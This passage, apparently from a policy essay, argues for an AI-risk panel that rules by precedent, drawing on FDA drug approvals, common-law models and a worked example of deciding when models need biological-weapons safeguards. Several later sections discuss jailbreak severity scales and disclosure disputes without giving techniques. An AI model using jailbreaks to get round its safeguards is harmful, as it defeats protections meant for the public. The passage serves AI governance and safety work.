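| 1983–1989 | 21 | 7 (33%) | 5 | 9 |
| 1990–1999 | 59 | 21 (36%) | 13 | 25 |
| 2000–2009 | 49 | 13 (27%) | 13 | 23 |
| 2010 to June 2014 | 33 | 12 (36%) | 15 | 6 |

One of the drugs the FDA approved case by case was elosulfase alfa, for a rare inherited disease. In a single trial of 176 patients, those who took it weekly could walk 22.5 metres further in six minutes than those on a placebo. Patients who took it every two weeks gained almost nothing, and neither group became significantly better at climbing stairs. The FDA's staff questioned whether the gain mattered to patients, but most of the advisory committee thought the evidence as a whole supported the drug. A company with similar results for another rare disease could cite this case.

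Sasinowski and colleagues wanted the FDA to show committees a one-page chart of these options before they voted. That would help members who thought the law always required two trials. But because the catalogue contains only approvals, a company could use it to find the weakest evidence the FDA had ever accepted, but not the similar evidence it had refused. Sasinowski's law firm also represents drug companies, and another reader might classify some drugs differently. Someone could use the newly published rejection letters to compile a more balanced catalogue.

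### The duty to explain a change

The FDA can't ignore its past decisions, but it is less strictly bound by them than a court is by its own. American courts can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court explained how this standard applies when an agency changes its policy. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television and then decided to punish broadcasters for them. The Court upheld the change by five votes to four.

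Under the ruling, an agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new position. It does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. An AI panel bound by precedent would have a similar duty.

The duty applies to the FDA. In 1997 a federal court stopped it from reviewing similar ultrasound products under different procedures without a good reason. In 2025 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that the FDA had changed its requirements for flavoured e-cigarettes after companies had applied. The Court accepted that such a change would need an explanation, but held that the FDA's refusals were consistent enough with its earlier guidance.

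Courts enforce the duty only if someone sues. A rejected company can go to court, but it will need the FDA's cooperation on its next drug, and judges usually defer to the agency on science. An overly lenient approval is even harder to challenge. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that doctors who opposed the FDA's looser rules for an abortion pill could not sue, because the rules did not injure them. The duty therefore discourages unexplained strictness more than unexplained leniency. An AI panel would need to give some outsider the right to challenge an exemption.

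Two changes in 2026 show how the duty works. In February, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that one trial with supporting evidence would be the new default for drug approval. They called this a change and gave reasons, including better biological knowledge and the cost of a major trial, which they put at $30 million to $150 million. Gibson Dunn's *One and Done* points out that the law has allowed approvals on this basis since 1997. But Prasad and Makary made the announcement in a medical journal, and former officials quoted in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

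The FDA handled a gene therapy for Huntington's disease less openly. The therapy's maker, uniQure, believed it had enough evidence to apply for approval, but the FDA disagreed. In March a senior official criticised the treatment at a press conference on condition of anonymity. In a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Diana DeGette accused the agency of contradicting its past guidance by demanding a new trial. If uniQure designed its study around that guidance, it would be fair to expect a detailed explanation from the FDA. The company's legal position is weaker, because under FDA regulations informal advice from staff does not bind the agency.

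### Learning, or a gradual lowering of the bar

On the favourable reading, the FDA made exceptions, saw how they worked, and turned the useful ones into general policy. It approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, and deaths from the disease later fell sharply. The share of conventional approvals in Sasinowski's catalogue hardly changed in three decades, so exceptions did not become steadily more common. Case-by-case approvals fell from 23 of 36 exceptions in the 2000s to 6 of 21 in the early 2010s, which suggests that written policy was catching up with practice. For amyloid drugs, the FDA accepted a doubtful surrogate endpoint but then obtained large trials that tested it.

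The unfavourable reading is that each exception became the starting point for the next. The catalogue can't rule this out, because it counts the drugs that received an exception without measuring how weak their evidence was. More than half of the new medicines of 2020 had only one major trial, according to BioPharma Dive, and in 2026 one trial became the default. In Duchenne, the evidence came too late to guide the decisions that followed. Sarepta reported in November 2025 that the trial meant to confirm the benefits of golodirsen and casimersen had missed its main goal. This was nine years after eteplirsen was approved and more than four years after the last drug in the series was.

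Precedent can lower the approval threshold even if no official intends it to. Suppose an agency wants evidence of strength 100, but the level it accepts varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 10. If applicants can always rely on the most lenient past decision, the effective threshold will be about 85 after 10 decisions and about 78 after 40. This happens only if approvals, but not refusals, count as precedents, which was roughly the case while the FDA kept its rejection letters private.

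The unfavourable reading fits Duchenne better and the favourable one fits amyloid drugs, mainly because a good trial arrived soon enough to affect the next decisions on amyloid drugs but not on Duchenne. Prompt trials are harder to get for rare diseases, but the FDA could have insisted that Sarepta have one well under way before approval. In 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to require this. An AI panel would usually have less time, since a laboratory study can take longer than the gap between model releases. If the panel exempted a model based on a quick test, it would need to start the slower study at once and stop later developers from citing the exemption until the results came in.

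## How precedents are corrected, expire and become rules

The FDA approved four Duchenne drugs before a trial could show whether a small increase in dystrophin helped patients. An AI panel could make the same kind of mistake even faster, so it needs ways to correct its rulings, retire them and eventually replace them with a written rule. Some economists think a body of precedent does some of this on its own.

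### How biased judges can improve the law

In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006) imagine a series of lawsuits about unleashed dogs that bite people. The two facts that matter are how aggressive the dog was and how crowded the place was. Each runs from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally likely. Ideally, the owner pays whenever the two numbers add up to at least 1.

The first case involves only the dog's temperament, so the first judge can set a cut-off only for that. A judge who favours owners might set it at 0.8. When a later case raises location, the second judge must keep that cut-off but can set different crowding limits for dogs above and below it. A judge who favours victims will set those limits to make more owners pay. But the law now takes account of two relevant facts instead of one, so courts make fewer mistakes overall.

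The table applies the model's formulas to lenient judges, who prefer a cut-off of 0.8, and strict ones, who prefer 0.2.

| Ruling | Owner wrongly pays | Owner wrongly excused | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient first judge considers only the dog | 2% | 32% | 34% |
| Strict second judge adds location | 22% | 1% | 23% |
| Lenient second judge adds location | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| Strict second judge overrules and considers only the dog | 32% | 2% | 34% |

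Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo theorem, after Benjamin Cardozo, the American judge who decided the 1916 car-wheel case. Cardozo thought that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another". The theorem holds that distinguishing improves the law on average, however biased the judges are, as long as changing the law takes them little effort. Judges only have to dislike mistakes, not aim to improve the law. Even a judge who favours victims then won't make a blameless owner pay for no reason. Some disagreement helps, because judges who are content with a precedent seldom bother to refine it.

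*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) argues that overruling has no such benefit. A judge who overrules replaces one cut-off with another and adds no new fact. If judges disagree strongly, the law swings back and forth as cases reach different judges. The parties can't be relied on to challenge only bad rules, because they will also challenge a good one if they expect a sympathetic court.

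This is a strong argument against letting new panel members discard rulings they dislike. It is much weaker when researchers have discovered that a test doesn't work, because the panel would then be acting on new information. A panel could therefore allow overruling only for new evidence or a clear error in the original record, although some rulings that were merely unwise would then survive.

### What fails with few cases and changing technology

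The theorem concerns the average over every order in which judges might hear cases, but an AI panel will get only one order. Suppose that wrongly excusing an owner does ten times as much harm as wrongly making one pay. If a strict judge rules first and a lenient judge then adds location to the rule, total mistakes fall from 34% to 23%, but the harm per 100 cases rises from 52 units to 219. In the opposite order, harm falls from 322 to 35. The average across the two orders falls from 187 to 127, but that doesn't help people subject to the first. Good and bad sequences may offset each other across many areas of law, but there may be only one body of rulings on novel biological weapons, with no others to offset a bad sequence.

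The theorem also assumes that equal numbers of judges lean each way. If developers paid for the panel or chose its members, most judges might lean towards exemption. Adding a relevant fact would then still reduce mistakes, but about 16 in every 17 of the remaining mistakes would be wrongful exemptions (third row of the table).

Finally, the model assumes that facts keep their meaning. Judges can start using a fact when it becomes relevant, but a fact they already use never stops being informative. That is reasonable for a fact like a dog's aggression, because aggressive dogs will still be dangerous in ten years. But a panel may learn almost nothing from a written biology test once harmless AI models can pass it.

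### A mistaken first ruling

Later judges in the model can't fully repair a poor first cut-off. If the first cut-off is 0.8, even an unbiased second judge makes mistakes in 17% of cases, compared with 12.5% if it is 0.5. Real panels could make this worse by copying earlier rulings without re-examining the reasons for them. A ruling that ten later panels had followed in this way would still rest on the first panel's judgement, even though it looked well tested.

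One remedy is to make the first ruling on any question provisional until a second panel has decided the same file without seeing the first answer. If each panel independently has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong when they agree is about 6% (0.04 / 0.68). They would disagree in 32% of cases, which would then need a third panel. These figures are too optimistic, because both panels would see the same evidence and might share the same blind spots. The second hearing also doubles the work, and developers would have to wait longer for an answer they could rely on.

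### A vivid case

Schauer argues in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* that a real dispute, which lawyers often say helps a judge see what a rule will do, can just as easily mislead. People judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, so they overestimate the risk of a hurricane if there was one last week. A judge has to decide one case, and may take it to be typical of all the cases the rule will cover.

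In 1964, for example, the US Supreme Court made it very hard for public officials to win libel cases. The official was suing in Alabama over criticism connected with the civil rights movement, and a large award could have crippled the movement. Schauer doubts that the Court would have written so protective a rule in an ordinary libel case, and notes that no other country adopted it in the next forty years. He admits that these examples may themselves be atypical, and that a shocking event can distort legislation too.

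Sherwin replied in *Judges as Rulemakers* that Schauer was very persuasive about the risks but perhaps too harsh on the common law as a whole. Rachlinski says courts build law from the ground up, one dispute at a time, while legislatures build it from the top down. Each approach misses different things, which is a reason to use both.

In the invented study of 60 volunteers, a panel might hear from a complete beginner who finished every task with the model's help, and rule that a model crosses the threshold if even one beginner does this. But a fifth of the volunteers who had only the internet also finished every task. At that rate, a group of 30 has a 99.9% chance of including at least one person who finishes, even if the model is useless.

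The panel could catch such errors by testing its draft reason on 20 routine determinations before publishing it. Routine cases matter because, as Schauer points out, a rule that works 99% of the time can look terrible to a court that sees only the other 1%. This check would add several days to a hearing, and whoever chose the 20 determinations would gain some influence over the result.

### Comparing each model with the last

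A developer can assess a new model quickly by comparing it with one it has already examined. Mowshowitz notes that in August 2026 Anthropic described its internal Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Such comparisons are informative, but a chain of them can hide a large change. If a panel treats a 5% gain as immaterial, and a developer releases a model with that gain every three weeks, ability can rise to 2.3 times its original level in a year (1.05¹⁷).

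One remedy is to compare every model with the same fixed baseline, as Anthropic does when it measures how much a model helps with novel weapons compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. This gets harder each year because testers have to keep the old models running, and volunteers who have grown used to better models may no longer behave like people in 2023.

A fixed baseline is also wrong for some questions. In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Its examples include Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

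If every developer's model improves at the same pace, none will seem to add much to what the others already offer, even as the total danger grows. A panel should therefore report how a model compares with both a fixed baseline and today's tools. Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover both absolute and marginal risk, which Mowshowitz welcomes. The comparison with the fixed baseline should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because otherwise the threshold would shift as other models improve.

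### Rulings that outlive their tests

An expiry date forces somebody to review an old ruling. It makes most sense for exemptions, because a reassuring result goes out of date faster than an alarming one. An exemption could lapse after a year, while an order to keep safeguards would stay in force until the developer produced new evidence. If the order also expired, developers could escape safeguards just by waiting.

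Short expiry periods leave a panel with few precedents. At the earlier estimate of 4 to 10 disputes a year in each subject, a panel whose rulings all lasted six months would have only 2 to 5 precedents in force at a time. That would be too few to save the panel much work or give developers much guidance.

Each ruling could instead state what finding would end it. For example, a ruling based on a written test might lapse when more than half of a set of harmless models pass. This keeps good precedents in force longer, but only works if someone reruns the test on those models every few months. Scheduled reviews are a useful backup, because without them old provisions can remain for decades, as some unused American sentencing rules did.

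*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes updating risk estimates continuously with a Bayesian network, which breaks a risk into linked events and assigns probabilities to them. In the paper's main example, phishing, a new study of how convincing AI-written emails are would change one part of the network, and software would recalculate the overall risk. A panel could use this to see which rulings a new result affected. But experts would have to guess many of the probabilities, and a precise-looking answer could hide how little they knew.

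### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

Mowshowitz's view that companies should need much stronger evidence to relax a threshold than to tighten one applies equally well to rulings. Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale has a simple version of this asymmetry. Raters calculate a level from the scores. They can then raise it if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because no fix is available soon, but they can't lower it.

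A rule against lowering ratings gradually biases them towards strictness. If raters would otherwise raise one rating in five by a level and lower another one in five by a level, blocking the reductions would raise the average by 0.2 of a level. Over several years, a panel with the same rule might burden harmless models with safeguards that no longer serve any purpose.

A panel could limit this by tightening restrictions at any time but loosening them only at a scheduled annual review, when no developer had a case before it. Developers would wait six months on average for relief from an outdated restriction. That delay seems reasonable for restrictions related to biological weapons, but may be too long for minor risks where unnecessary safeguards block a lot of useful work.

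### Turning rulings into a written scale

Once several rulings follow the same pattern, the panel can write it down as a rule. It lists the facts that decided each case, drafts the rule, and checks how many past outcomes the rule reproduces. It then has to explain any mismatch, either as a mistake in the old ruling or as an exception that belongs in the rule.

Company thresholds leave plenty of room for this, because many depend on words such as "significant". The cyberattack thresholds that Jackson and colleagues compare include more specific ones from Magic, a smaller AI company. One of its tests is whether a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues think thresholds should be quantitative, so that developers know when they are getting close.

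A rule can be a graded scale instead of a single cut-off. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for the severity of jailbreaks. The forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and its director, Meserole (2026), listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the scale as covering how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easily someone can use it. The scale resembles the system that security researchers use to rate software flaws.

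Separate categories help people see where they disagree. Two experts who both call a jailbreak "serious" may find that one is worried about its power and the other about how many people could use it. To give an overall rating, people also have to decide how much a high score in one category makes up for a low score in another, which the result model of precedent leaves open. Rulings could supply evidence for those weights, but people designing a new scale have to choose them largely by judgement.

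Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside researchers but dispute how severe a jailbreak is and decide alone when to fix it. Shared categories may narrow such disputes, but a company that applies the scale to jailbreaks of its own models can still give them low severity scores.

### A threshold, a ruling and a rewrite

These remedies fit together in a system that uses a written threshold for clear cases and precedent for the rest. For known biological weapons, the panel might presume that a model gives significant help to novices if it passes at least 10 of 12 quick tests. The developer would then have to release it with safeguards, but could rebut the presumption with a volunteer study. The study would measure how many more people complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks with the model than with the internet and the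 AI models of 2023, and the cut-off would be a gain of 15 percentage points.

If the study's whole 95% confidence interval is below 15, the developer can remove the safeguards without a hearing. If the whole interval is above 15, the safeguards stay. If the interval includes 15, the panel hears the case, and the developer must persuade it that the safeguards are unnecessary.

This definition of a close case discourages small studies, because they produce wide intervals. When about 20% of people finish without the model, a study needs about 55 volunteers in each group to avoid a hearing if it finds no gain, and about 570 if it finds a gain of 10 percentage points. Most models with middling results would therefore go to the panel. A critic could also request a hearing on a model that passed fewer than 10 quick tests, for example by showing that the developer had made little effort to elicit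 its abilities.

Once a year, the panel would use its rulings to propose a new threshold. A separate body, such as a standards organisation, would adopt or reject the proposal, so the panel would not have the final say over the rules it applies. With so few disputes a year, changing the threshold may not save much work, but developers could learn what the panel will require without reading every ruling.

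### One model from test to revised threshold

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Alder in March. It passes 11 of the 12 quick tests, so the developer releases it with safeguards and starts a study with 200 volunteers in each group. In the July results, 64 people finished the tasks with Alder and 40 without it. The gain is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 21. A fixed cut-off of 15 points applied to the best estimate would clear the model, but the interval includes 15, so the case goes to the panel.

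The developer cites an earlier ruling that exempted a model with a gain of 11 points. A critic points out that 52% of volunteers got past the hardest step with Alder, compared with 24% without it, and that the earlier model showed no such gain. The panel distinguishes the earlier case and keeps the safeguards. It reasons that a determined person could practise the easier steps, so help with the hardest one matters more than the overall gain suggests. The panel tests this reasoning on 20 routine files before publishing it, and a second panel reaches the same result from the same record.

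By December the panel has made eight rulings on the subject.

| Gain in percentage points | At least doubled success at the hardest step | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | No | No |
| 8 | No | No |
| 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | No | No |
| 11 | No | No |
| 12 (Alder) | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | No | Yes |
| 17 | No | Yes |

The old cut-off of 15, applied to the best estimates, matches five of the eight outcomes. A rule that requires safeguards at 12 points, or at 9 if the model at least doubles success at the hardest step, matches all eight. For models that don't double success at that step, any cut-off above 11 and up to 13 would fit the rulings, and the panel chooses 12 because it considers a missed danger worse than a false alarm. For models that do, it chooses 9, the lowest gain it has ruled on, because a lower cut-off would cover cases nobody has argued.

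A perfect match with eight cases is weak evidence that the rule is right. The studies have margins of error of about 8 points, so the difference between a gain of 11 and one of 13 could easily be due to chance. The panel therefore checks the draft against the year's routine cases and invites comments before sending it to the standards body. Once the new threshold takes effect, the eight rulings remain useful as examples of what its wording means, but they no longer override it.

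The next model, Birch, shows a gain of 20 points, with an interval from about 11 to 29, and more than doubles success at the hardest step. The whole interval is above the new threshold of 9, so the safeguards stay without a hearing. Birch would have needed a hearing under the old threshold of 15, which falls inside the interval. A model with a gain of 7 points would still go to the panel if its study had only 200 volunteers in each group. Its developer might then dispute which step is the hardest, and the panel's answer would go into the next rewrite.
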